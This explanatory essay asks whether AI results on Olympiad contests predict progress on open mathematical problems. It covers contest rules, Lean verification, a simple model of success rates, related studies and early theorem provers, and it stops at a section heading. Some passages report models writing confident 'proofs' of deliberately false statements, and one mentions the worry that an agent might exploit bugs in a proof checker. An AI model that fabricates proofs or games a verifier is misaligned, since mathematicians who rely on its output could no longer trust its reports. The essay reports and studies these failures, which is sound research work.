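# What Olympiad results predict about AI progress on open mathematical problems

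## Contest problems, open problems and the forecasting question

Researchers test the mathematical ability of AI systems on two kinds of problem. *Known-answer problems* come from contests and purpose-built question sets, and their setters already know a solution. *Open problems* are precise statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Scores on known-answer problems are easy to produce and compare, so forecasters have used them to estimate when AI will begin to solve open problems. This assumes that ability carries over from contests to research. It may not, because a contestant knows that there is a solution to find and a researcher does not.

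Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Forecasters who used Olympiad results to predict progress on open problems, and those who thought such results had no predictive value, can therefore check their predictions against sixteen months of results.

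### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition for school students under 20. Seven countries took part in the first contest, held in Romania in 1959. The 2026 contest, in Shanghai, had 666 contestants in 117 teams, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

Each country sends up to six students to the IMO. They sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours, and they work alone with only writing and drawing instruments. Markers award up to seven points per problem, so a perfect score is 42. Full marks require a complete proof, and a correct answer without justification falls well short of that. According to the IMO, only a few contestants solve all six problems in a given year, and in some years only one or none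 do.

About half of the contestants win a medal. The organisers set the boundaries after marking so that gold, silver and bronze medals are awarded in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 3. In 2025 the minimum scores were 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2025 results*, 2025). All three British gold medallists scored 35 by solving five problems completely and earning no points on the sixth. The AI systems credited with "gold level" also scored 35.

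Under the IMO's *Regulations*, every participating country except the host may propose up to six problems for the contest and must include a solution with each. Proposals should be new, should stay within pre-university mathematics and may not have appeared in any other competition. The IMO's *Problems with Solutions* (2024) reports 229 proposals from 63 countries for the 2024 contest. A committee appointed by the host cuts the proposals to a shortlist of around 30, according to the Canadian Mathematical Society's *2025 Samuel Beatty Report* (2025). The jury, which consists mainly of the team leaders, picks six problems in the days before the contest and approves a marking scheme for each. A leader who recognises a shortlisted problem, or whose students have met it, must tell the rest of the jury.

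Before contestants see an Olympiad problem, its proposer and the selection committee have both seen a written solution, and the jury has agreed on how to mark answers.

### Proofs, conjectures and open problems

A *proof* is a finite chain of reasoning from axioms or previously proved results to the statement being proved. It covers every case. Checking a claim about whole numbers for the first billion of them provides evidence, and may justify believing the claim, but does not prove it.

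Five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO require an answer as well as a proof. In Problem 6, as worded in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 IMO Problems*, Matilda places rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid of unit squares, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The contestant must find the smallest number of tiles she needs, which is 2112. Drawing one arrangement is enough to show that 2112 tiles work. The harder part is proving that no arrangement works with 2111. All six members of the British team scored zero on this problem.

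A *conjecture* is a precise statement that someone has proposed as true without a proof, usually because examples or analogies support it. To *resolve* a conjecture is to prove or disprove it. The most common way to disprove one is to find a *counterexample*, a single case in which the statement fails. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A single exception would disprove it, however many other even numbers fit.

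The Jacobian conjecture was disproved this way in July 2026 for three or more variables. It concerns maps that take a point with *n* coordinates to another, where each new coordinate is a polynomial in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches volume near a given point. According to the conjecture, if that determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the original. Alpöge, working with the model Claude Fable 5, announced a map in three variables that meets the condition but sends two different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Anyone can extend the example to four or more variables by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged. The construction needs at least three variables, and the two-variable case, Liu writes, "remains wide open".

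Open problems include unresolved conjectures, questions with no favoured answer, and requests for an object that nobody has managed to build. An open problem may have no resolution. Liu gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Mathematicians can neither prove nor refute it from the standard axioms of mathematics.

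Failure on an open problem is harder to interpret than failure on an Olympiad problem, because an Olympiad problem is known to have a solution, while what an open problem asks for may not exist. For this reason, the *FrontierMath* collection of open problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, leaves out requests for counterexamples to conjectures that mathematicians generally believe, such as Goldbach's. An AI system's failure to find such a counterexample would carry no information.

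### What Lean does

Open problems have no marking scheme like the one Olympiad markers use, and specialist referees can take months to check a long proof. *Lean* is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the whole argument as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the theorem only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes it as the most popular language of its type among mathematicians and says the main reason to use it is Mathlib, a large library of checked mathematics on which new proofs can build.

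People still have to check part of a proof written in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, advises running several tests on AI-generated Lean code before trusting it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that volunteers ran four on the Riemann proof. They confirmed that Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, that the code compiled, that it proved that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Software can do most of this work, but it cannot judge whether a formula in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. For that, the volunteers relied on number theorists who had vetted the statement.

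The independent checkers guard against a different problem, a bug in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in such bugs in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them, and a fear that an AI agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, had seen no agent try this unless explicitly asked to.

### Four kinds of problem

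Dividing problems into known-answer and open is too coarse for judging AI results, because the significance of a success depends on who has solved the problem before and whether the solution was published. There are four cases, which can be ranked.

Problems with a published solution are at the bottom. Matilda's tiles is one of them, since its answer and proof are now public. Both may be in the training data of a model trained after July 2025, in which case a correct solution could be partly recall. *Contamination* is the usual word for having a problem's solution, or something close to it, in the training data.

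Other problems have been solved, but their solutions are not public. The IMO keeps its shortlist confidential until the following year's contest is over, so the two dozen or so problems that the jury does not choose each July stay unpublished for a year, though team leaders have the solutions. If the secrecy holds, contamination cannot explain an AI system's success on these problems, but the system can still know that somebody has solved them. Professional mathematics also supplies problems of this kind. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a test for AI systems made up of ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their current research.

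The next level consists of problems that are listed as open but have already been solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and a public database tracks which remain unsolved. Around January 2026, AI systems produced solutions to some of the problems listed as open, including Erdős Problem 397. Liu notes that this was also Problem 3 from the first day of China's 2012 Olympiad team selection test. A solver who did not know this faced the same uncertainty as a researcher, so the success is still meaningful, but the problem was within reach of a strong school student.

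At the top are problems that really are open, such as the two-variable Jacobian conjecture. It can be hard to tell whether a problem listed as open belongs here or one level down, with problems that already have a solution in the literature. Finding an old solution settles the question, but a failed search only makes it less likely that one exists.

### Three questions about the future

"Do Olympiad results predict progress on open problems?" combines three questions: whether success on contests implies that AI will solve any open problems, how soon, and how many. A forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

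Liu gives several reasons for caution about whether AI will solve open problems. Contest mathematics is a little like chess, with a fixed syllabus, a guaranteed solution to every problem and a large archive of past papers to train on. In research, a technique that solved one problem often fails on the next. A proof can take a person months or years, and one wrong lemma early on invalidates everything that depends on it. It is hard to know whether a partial result is progress. Journals print finished proofs without the failed attempts, so a model trained on them learns little about how the proofs were found. On the other hand, both contests and research require a complete and correct proof, and the IMO takes care to use problems that nobody has seen.

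The answer to this question is "yes" if AI solves a single open problem. That is a lower bar than it sounds, because open problems differ enormously in difficulty and some are open mainly because few people have tried them. Liu reports that mathematicians regarded the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. Problem 728, for example, was open but minor, and was solved with known methods. A forecast that "AI will solve open problems" is therefore very weak unless it names the problems or specifies how important they must be.

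A contest score measures ability at a single moment, but predicting how soon AI will solve open problems requires a rate of progress. The length of the wait also depends on the endpoint chosen. About six months separate Olympiad gold from those first Erdős proofs, and sixteen months separate it from the Riemann hypothesis. The models behind the 2026 results were newer than the ones that took the 2025 Olympiad problems, so the interval reflects both the pace of AI development and the distance between contest problems and open ones, and a forecaster in July 2025 had to estimate both.

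The number of open problems AI will solve depends on its *success rate*, the number of problems resolved divided by the number attempted. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four open Erdős problems on its own in a study of 700. This shows that AI can solve open problems, but the success rate was below one per cent. Success rates at the Olympiad are easy to compare because every contestant has the same six problems and the same nine hours. With open problems, the people running the system choose which ones to attempt and set the *budget*, meaning the money, computing or time allowed for one attempt. A problem is *within reach* of a solver if the solver could resolve it on some practical budget, but a failed attempt on a small budget doesn't show whether it is. The success rate can therefore rise because someone chose easier problems or allowed longer attempts,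 even if the system hasn't changed.

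## What a solver gains from knowing that a solution exists

Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad concerns a polynomial *P* with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some whole number *k* smaller than the degree of *P*, every polynomial of degree *k* that divides *P* has at least one coefficient equal to zero. Contestants had to prove that *P* has a non-real root.

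A contestant given this problem can infer several things that aren't in its statement, each of which narrows the search for a proof.

### What a contestant can infer

When an Olympiad problem asks for a proof, the claim is known to be true, so a contestant can spend the whole exam looking for a proof. A researcher who found the same statement in an old notebook would have to split their time between trying to prove it and looking for a counterexample.

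Olympiad contestants know that a short proof exists. The US Olympiad allows four and a half hours for three problems, so the setters expect an argument that a student can find and write up in about ninety minutes. An approach that splits into forty cases is therefore probably the wrong one. Suppose a solver has ten plausible moves at every step. There are 100,000 sequences of five moves and ten billion sequences of ten, so knowing that a proof takes at most five moves, rather than ten, removes nearly all of the search.

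Problem setters also keep to school mathematics, so contestants can ignore most of the techniques a professional would consider. If that leaves three plausible moves per step instead of ten, the number of possible five-move sequences falls from 100,000 to 243.

Every hypothesis is probably needed, because setters rarely include unnecessary conditions. Here the contestant can ask why the constant term must not be zero. Without that condition, *P* could be *x*³ − *x*, whose roots are −1, 0 and 1. For *k* = 2, the polynomials of degree 2 that divide *P* are, up to a constant factor, *x*² − *x*, *x*² + *x* and *x*² − 1. Each has a zero coefficient even though all the roots of *P* are real, so the claim fails. A contestant who finds this example knows that the proof must use the condition on the constant term. Inferences like this can mislead, though. In the problem of Matilda's tiles, a contestant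 could reasonably have assumed that the grid's side was 2025 only because of the year, but the answer, 2112 = 2025 + 2 × 45 − 3, depends on 2025 being the square of 45.

Finally, knowing that other people have solved the problem in the time available gives a solver reason to keep working on it. The solver only has to decide whether another half hour would earn more points on a different problem.

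### What a researcher cannot assume

A researcher working on an open problem has none of these assurances. The statement may be false, as the Jacobian conjecture turned out to be in three or more variables. Mathematicians tried for decades to prove it, and the map that refutes it fits in one social media post, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*.

The standard axioms of mathematics may not settle an open problem either way. The continuum hypothesis is the classic example of this *independence*, and nobody can rule it out in advance for most open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. An AI system must prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean, so it can solve a task whose conjecture is false but not one whose conjecture is independent. One of the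 68 is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance exactly 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that the axioms may not determine which.

Some conjectures must be true if they are independent of the axioms. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, some even number would be an exception, and a finite calculation on that number would prove the conjecture false. So if the axioms cannot refute it, it is true. A solver trying to prove it from those axioms could still work forever without success.

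The problem may also be misstated, so that a solver resolves something easier than its author had in mind. Or it may be true, provable and correctly stated, but beyond present methods. Fermat wrote down his last theorem in the 1630s, but Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994 using theories from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so no amount of effort would have been enough in 1700.

In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 40 per cent of its open problems have no solution in the required form, which is an object that a program can check. One reason is that a program can confirm that an object works but cannot confirm that none exists. Even a perfect solver would then solve only 60 to 90 per cent of the problems.

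### A model of success and failure

Suppose a solver can solve only a share *r* of the problems on a list, and one attempt with a fixed budget solves each of those with probability *f*. The expected success rate is then *r* × *f*.

A failed attempt is evidence that the problem is out of reach. Out-of-reach problems make up a share 1 − *r* of the list, and all of them fail. Problems that are within reach but that the attempt misses make up a share *r*(1 − *f*). Failures add up to 1 − *rf* of the list, so after one failure the chance that the problem is within reach is

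*r*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *rf*).

With *r* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.8, this is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. For a contest problem, where *r* = 1, it stays at 1 no matter how many attempts fail.

| Case | *r* | *f* | Success rate, first attempt | Chance within reach after one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, strong solver | 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Open problems, same solver | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
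| Open problems, half within reach | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40% | 17% | 4% |
| Open problems, tiny budget | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5% | 49% | 47% |

The formula implies different rules for when to give up on open problems and contest problems. Suppose an attempt costs $300 and a solution is worth $1,500. On an open problem with *r* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.8, the first attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success and is worth $600 on average, so it is worth making. If it fails, a second attempt has a 13 per cent chance and is worth only $200, so a rational solver stops. On a contest problem with the same *f*, every new attempt has an 80 per cent chance and is worth $1,200, so the solver should keep trying until it succeeds.

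Quitting early makes sense only after a serious attempt. In the last row of the table, *f* is 0.05, as it might be if an AI system stopped after a few minutes. A failure then lowers the chance that the problem is within reach only from 50 per cent to 49.

The model assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw with the same *f*. Real problems vary, so a failure also suggests that this problem is hard for this solver, which is why sensible contestants move on to another question. Repeated attempts by one AI model also tend to succeed on the same problems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 on problems with known answers solved only one that no other run had solved. The value of *r* is not exactly 1 for every contestant, since a weak one might never solve the hardest problem, but 1 is a fair approximation for a system that wins gold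 medals.

Under that approximation, a contest score estimates *f* but gives no information about *r*, because the organisers fixed *r* when they chose the problems. A solver with *f* = 0.9 scores 90 per cent on a contest and 9 per cent on a list of open problems with *r* = 0.1, and nobody could predict the second score from the first alone. A success rate of 9 per cent on open problems does not determine *f* and *r* either, since it fits *r* = 0.1 with *f* = 0.9 and equally well *r* = 0.9 with *f* = 0.1. In the first case the solver has found nearly everything it can, so further attempts would add little, whereas in the second they would find much more.

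The chance of success, *f*, may not carry over from contests to open problems either, because it depends on the kind of problem and the budget. An open problem within reach may need a proof many times longer than any contest answer.

The results for the 68 Erdős problems show that one low score can mislead. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI models one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and the others scored zero. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's (2026) list of results. If all 17 were within GPT-6 Astra's reach on some budget, then *r* was at least 0.25 and *f* at $300 was about 0.12 at most. That assumption is generous, because the count includes solutions by people and other models. Still, a reader who took the 3 per cent as the share of these problems that could be solved that autumn would have been wrong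 by a factor of eight.

### George Dantzig's homework

In the model, a solver's belief about *r* determines how long the solver keeps trying. The best-known illustration is a story about George Dantzig, who later invented the simplex method for planning under constraints. Dantzig tells it in *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (Albers and Reid, 1986). In 1939, as a new doctoral student at Berkeley, he arrived late to a class given by the statistician Jerzy Neyman and copied down two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. They seemed a little harder than usual, and he handed in his answers some days later with an apology for taking so long.

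About six weeks later, Neyman came to Dantzig's house with an introduction to one of the solutions, ready to send off for publication. Both problems were famous open questions in statistics. When Dantzig needed a thesis topic a year later, Neyman said he would accept the two solutions in a binder. *George B. Dantzig* (Cottle, 2024), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, confirms the outline of this story.

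Dantzig told the story on an aeroplane to a minister, who put it in a book about positive thinking. The minister concluded that Dantzig would have become discouraged and failed if he had known the problems were unsolved. Dantzig called the published version "a bit garbled and exaggerated but essentially correct". Other versions are less accurate, including one reproduced by Snopes in which the homework is an exam and the problem has defeated mathematicians since Einstein.

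In the model's terms, Dantzig wrongly took *r* to be 1 and so had no reason to stop. But the story is weak evidence that the mistake caused his success, because we can't know whether he would have solved the problems had he known they were open. People also retell the story because he succeeded, and would not hear about a student who mistook an open problem for homework and failed. Dantzig was also exceptionally well trained, having solved more than ten thousand geometry problems, by his own count, while still at school.

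Abraham Wald's work, also described in the interview, is a better reason for doubt, because he reached one of the same results as a researcher, without mistaking the problem for homework. Around 1950 Wald, a statistician, was about to publish a paper when someone pointed out that its main result was the same as Dantzig's second homework solution, and the two published jointly. Both problems must already have been within reach, and believing that *r* is 1 does not help with a problem that is out of reach.

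### False and unsolvable statements

An experiment can separate the belief that a solution exists from the fact by giving a solver a problem that looks like a contest question but has no solution. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) did this in *BrokenMath*, starting with more than 600 problems from 2025 contests. They gave GPT-5-mini each problem with its solution and asked for a plausible but false version. An IMO medallist on the team then edited the altered statements and removed those that were meaningless or too easy to spot as false. That left 501 false statements, 318 from proof problems and 183 from problems with a final answer.

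One example alters a polynomial problem from the US Olympiad so that it asks for a proof that *P* has no nonreal root. The polynomial *x*² + 1 is a counterexample with *k* = 1. Neither of its roots is real, so no polynomial of degree 1 with real coefficients divides it, and the condition about zero coefficients holds automatically.

Petrov and colleagues gave the false statements to eleven models and counted how often each responded with a "proof". Five runs of GPT-5-mini classified the responses by majority vote, and agreed with human labels on 95 per cent of a sample of 240. GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 28.5 per cent of the false statements, compared with 33.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst of the eleven.

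On the proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 20.8 per cent of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.2 per cent when it could not. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 32.2 and 54.8 per cent. A solver working on an open problem is always in the second situation, since nobody has solved the true version. The comparison is only suggestive, because every problem in the set is at or below undergraduate level.

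Petrov and colleagues also asked one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, which is a true claim. It tried to do so in 97.7 per cent of cases, though it had offered proofs of 55.5 per cent of the false statements. What it tried to prove therefore depended heavily on the prompt. Following the prompt is reasonable for a contestant, who can rely on the setters to ask only for proofs of true statements, but a researcher working on an open problem has no such guarantee.

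Telling models to check the statement before starting on a proof lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by about 34 percentage points, but no model's rate fell to zero. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on examples of the desired behaviour lowered its rate only from 55.5 to 50.9 per cent. All of these models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. Lean rejects any proof of a false statement, but a system can still use its whole budget trying to prove one.

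*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a later test, BrokenArXiv, which runs on the MathArena evaluation platform and draws each month on new research papers. A language model rewrites a result from a paper into a claim that the paper shows is false, and a human reviewer checks it. The model under test is asked to *attempt* to prove the claim, which leaves it free to object. It scores zero for a supposed proof and three points for saying that the claim is false.

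*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 313 solvable problems, from high-school to Olympiad level, and 1,102 unsolvable variants with a missing or contradictory condition. The prompts ranged from a plain request to a strong hint that the problem might be unsolvable. For every model, stronger hints produced more correct refusals on the unsolvable problems. Refusals on the solvable problems rose much less and stayed rare.

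They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The "solvable" probe predicted whether the problem was in fact solvable, and the "answer" probe predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable in its answer. Hints mostly changed the second. For Gemma 4 31B on unsolvable problems, the strong hint flipped only the "answer" probe in 55 per cent of cases and only the "solvable" probe in 8 per cent. This suggests that the models often had some internal sign that a problem was defective but attempted it anyway because the prompt implied that there was something to find. However, a contest problem with a missing condition is very different from an open conjecture, and these results give no reason to expect that a probe could reveal whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

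### Telling a model that a problem is open, or solvable

The cleanest test would give a model the same solvable problem under different labels. Sai (2026), in *When Math Models Think a Problem Is Unsolved*, tried this with 20 problems and one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Sai presented each problem with a neutral label and with labels calling it already solved, from a contest, or possibly open. The model got 60 per cent right under the neutral label and 45 per cent under the "open" one, a difference of three problems. When Sai asked for the final answer before the explanation, to check whether the layout of the answers had caused some of the errors, the model got 55 per cent right under both labels. Sai concludes that the first gap was largely an effect of format, and with 20 problems it could also have been chance.

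In an informal test in July 2026, the blog minimaxir (2026) showed several models the real counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and presented it as the work of a cat on a keyboard. Checking the map is routine algebra. One model accepted the counterexample, and another said it failed to disprove the conjecture. GPT-5.6 Sol, asked who deserved the credit, called for extra verification because the conjecture "remains a major open problem". Caution is sensible given the supposed source, but this response shows that a problem's reputation can affect how a model judges a correct answer.

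In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, after being told to assume that a proof existed. The conjecture says that in a network of points joined by edges, if no single edge is the only link between two parts of the network, then some collection of closed loops uses every edge exactly twice. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* contains this instruction: "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists." The prompt also tells the model not to reply that the problem is open or search the web to find out whether it is, and to work for at least eight hours before giving up.

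These instructions give the model two of the contestant's advantages: it can assume the claim is true and expect persistence to lead to a proof. OpenAI did not know whether the claim was true or whether persistence would succeed. A model instructed this way may produce a faulty proof of a false claim, which is the failure *BrokenMath* measures. The prompt guards against this by assigning some of up to 64 parallel agents to look for errors in every candidate proof. The proof was also released with a Lean formalization, which provided a further check, according to *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026). The model did not need the eight hours and finished in just under one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

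Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the effort. He suggested that people behave similarly: once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, so it stays unsolved and keeps its reputation. If so, some famous open problems are more likely to be within reach than decades of failure suggest, because many of the attempts were half-hearted. However, one success cannot show how much the prompt's wording mattered, and OpenAI published no run of the same model with the same 64 agents and a prompt that only stated the conjecture.

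Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that models stop early on open problems because training has left them underestimating their own abilities. Goedecke supports this with examples, such as older models that would count to ten and then skip to a hundred, but offers no controlled comparison. Goedecke expects the problem to fade as reports of AI discoveries enter the training data.

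Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) give better evidence, in *OpenFrontiers*, that agents miss solutions by stopping early. They collected problems that were open at the start of 2026 and had since been solved, then tested seven AI agents on 40 of them. In the main condition, the agents had no internet access and one three-hour attempt per problem to produce a proof in Lean. The problem files did not reveal that solutions existed. Left alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two GPT models stopped early, with median attempts lasting between 0.3 and 4.1 minutes.

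Yao and colleagues then repeated the test with software that restarted the session whenever an agent stopped and told the agent how much of its budget remained. GPT-6.1 Sol gained the most, solving 7 problems instead of 2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which had solved none the first time, solved 4 and 2. The four open-weight models, which had mostly worked longer in the first test, changed by at most two problems, and one did worse.

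The numbers are small, and a difference of two problems could be luck. Some of the gains may also reflect contamination, because OpenAI models had produced the original solutions to 21 of the 40 problems. After Yao and colleagues removed problems that a model's own family had solved, or whose solutions predated its training cutoff, GPT-6.1 Sol still improved from 2 to 4 out of 15 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0 to 3 out of 30. Restarting did not always produce more work, and most of Claude Sonnet 5.5's attempts stalled, with the model repeating that no progress was possible.

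Even with the restarts, the best agent solved only 7 of 40 problems that other solvers had already resolved. In the runs without live web access, 44 of the 53 successes were on three problems that people had solved with short constructions, which makes those three the closest in the set to contest problems.

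## Theorem provers from 1956 to 2016

Computers began to prove known theorems in the 1950s, and their programmers soon forecast that machines would settle open questions too. The history of these programs is earlier evidence of how long machines take to move from known theorems to open questions, and which open questions they settle first.

### The Logic Theorist and Hao Wang's programs

In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the Logic Theorist. They took its test problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The problems belong to the *propositional calculus*, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". One of them, numbered 2.45, states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false.

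The program worked backwards from the theorem. It looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that matched the goal or reduced it to an easier one, then repeated the process on the easier goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this method *heuristic*, meaning that it resembled human problem-solving and might fail. They contrasted it with generating every possible proof until the right one appears. According to Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics* (2003), they called the exhaustive method the British Museum algorithm because it is like searching the museum for an object by examining the whole collection.

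The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems it attempted. It proved theorem 2.45 in 12 minutes and failed on theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes. In most of its 14 failures, it ran out of time or memory.

The logician Hao Wang wrote a much faster program at IBM in the summer of 1958 and described it in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). Its method is in effect to assume that a theorem is false and follow the consequences. If 2.45 were false, "P or Q" would be false while P was true. But "P or Q" is false only if P is false, so P would be both true and false, which is impossible. Wang's rules do this for any formula of the propositional calculus. Each rule removes one "and", "or", "not" or "if", so the process must end in either a proof or a counterexample.

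This program proved the same 52 theorems in under five minutes, most of it spent reading the input and printing the results. Theorem 2.45 took about three seconds and 2.31 about six. Wang then extended the method to the *predicate calculus*, which adds "for all" and "there exists", and reported that it proved all of the nearly 400 purely logical theorems in *Principia*. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, 376 of them took nine minutes, after Wang had spent seven hours coding them.

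Wang thought Newell, Shaw and Simon had made the Logic Theorist's heuristics look good by comparing them with the hopeless British Museum algorithm. Martin Davis, who had written a theorem prover of his own in 1954, partly defends them in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* (2001). He points out that they wanted to imitate how a person looks for proofs, not to find proofs quickly. But he agrees that they invited the criticism by writing as if the British Museum algorithm were the only alternative.

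Wang's perfect score on 400 theorems from *Principia* was little guide to how his program would do on other statements in the same logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide every statement of the predicate calculus, but all the *Principia* theorems turned out to belong to a simple class for which a procedure exists. Wang concluded, in a passage that Davis quotes, that even in a fairly rich field the theorems people prove mostly use a very small part of its resources.

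Another of Wang's programs made up its own theorems. It formed and tested about 14,000 propositions in an hour and kept about 1,000 that it classed as nontrivial. Wang was disappointed that too many of these were still trivial, as it was harder to program a computer to choose worthwhile theorems than to prove them.

### The forecast of 1957

In 1957, Simon and Newell told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new ...". They made three other predictions for the same period, about a computer chess champion, music that critics would value, and theories in psychology, and published all four in 1958. Simon gives these dates in an email, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), though Beeson believes Simon first made the forecast in 1956. According to the text reproduced in Conversable Economist's *1957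 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell based all four predictions on recent programs and the speed of research.

The mathematical prediction requires a computer to discover a theorem that is both new and important. A program came close to producing a new theorem within the ten years. In 1966, the interactive prover SAM derived an equation while a user was guiding it towards a known theorem, and the user noticed that the equation answered a related open question. Beeson quotes the common view that this was the first new mathematical result found with an automated prover's help.

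### Resolution and the size of the search

Most later provers build on *resolution*, a rule that John Alan Robinson published in 1965. It works on statements made of alternatives joined by "or". If one statement contains a claim and another contains its negation, the rule merges the two statements and drops the claim and its negation. For example, "the key is in the drawer or the key is in the coat" and "the key is not in the drawer or the drawer is locked" together imply "the key is in the coat or the drawer is locked".

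The rule also applies to general statements, because a matching step called *unification* finds what each variable must stand for. Given "x is not a whale or x is a mammal" and "Moby Dick is a whale", unification sets x to Moby Dick, and the rule then yields "Moby Dick is a mammal".

To prove a theorem, the program adds the theorem's negation to the axioms and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. Robinson proved that the rule can always produce a contradiction if the theorem follows from the axioms. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the search may never end if the theorem does not follow. Someone watching an unfinished search therefore can't tell whether it needs another day or will run forever, and a researcher working on an open problem is in the same position.

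In practice the number of deductions explodes. Beeson gives a worst-case estimate for a program that starts with three axioms, combines every pair of formulas, adds the results to the set and repeats. The size of the set roughly squares each round, so after *n* rounds it holds about 2 to the power 2ⁿ formulas. After seven rounds that is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Yet Otter, a prover from Argonne National Laboratory, often finds proofs 30 rounds deep, which it can do only by skipping almost all the possible deductions.

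Larry Wos, who led much of the Argonne work, found one way to keep provers from pursuing irrelevant deductions by studying a small theorem they could not prove in 1962. The theorem is about groups, which are sets with an operation somewhat like multiplication. If every element of a group gives the identity when combined with itself, then the order in which elements are combined makes no difference. A program that starts by combining the general axioms of group theory will produce many facts that don't help prove this. Wos separated the axioms from the facts particular to the problem, and required every new deduction to use at least one of the particular facts or something derived from them. With this strategy, Otter finds a six-step proof.

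Other strategies handle equations or discard long formulas as soon as they appear. A length limit can make an otherwise infeasible search feasible, but the proof may need one of the discarded formulas. If a search with a limit of 20 symbols fails, one with a limit of 30 may succeed.

Better methods made provers much faster on known theorems. One such theorem says that if *x*³ = *x* for every element of a ring (a system with addition and multiplication), then multiplication in that ring does not depend on order. Until 1988 a computer needed ten hours to find the 52-step proof, and then a prover called RRL did it in two minutes.

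### Questions settled with Otter

Wos and colleagues used Otter on open questions, many of them about how few axioms a theory needs. Logicians had long wondered, for example, whether a single formula, XCB, was enough to derive every theorem of the logic of "if and only if". Otter helped to prove in April 2002 that it was. Beeson writes that until then people would not say which answer was more likely.

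Beeson counted fewer than 100 theorems first proved by computer as of 2003, though what counts as a theorem or a computer proof is partly a matter of taste. The New York Times wrote in 1996 that earlier computer-proved theorems had been easy to prove. The group at Argonne National Laboratory objected in *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* that many had been quite difficult.

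People did much of the work in these successes. Otter has so many settings that running it is, in Beeson's words, "more of an art than a science". No single strategy solved all of the hard problems on the published lists. Experts chose the rules and settings for each problem by trial and error, and a newcomer who gave Otter only the problem would probably get no proof.

### The Robbins problem

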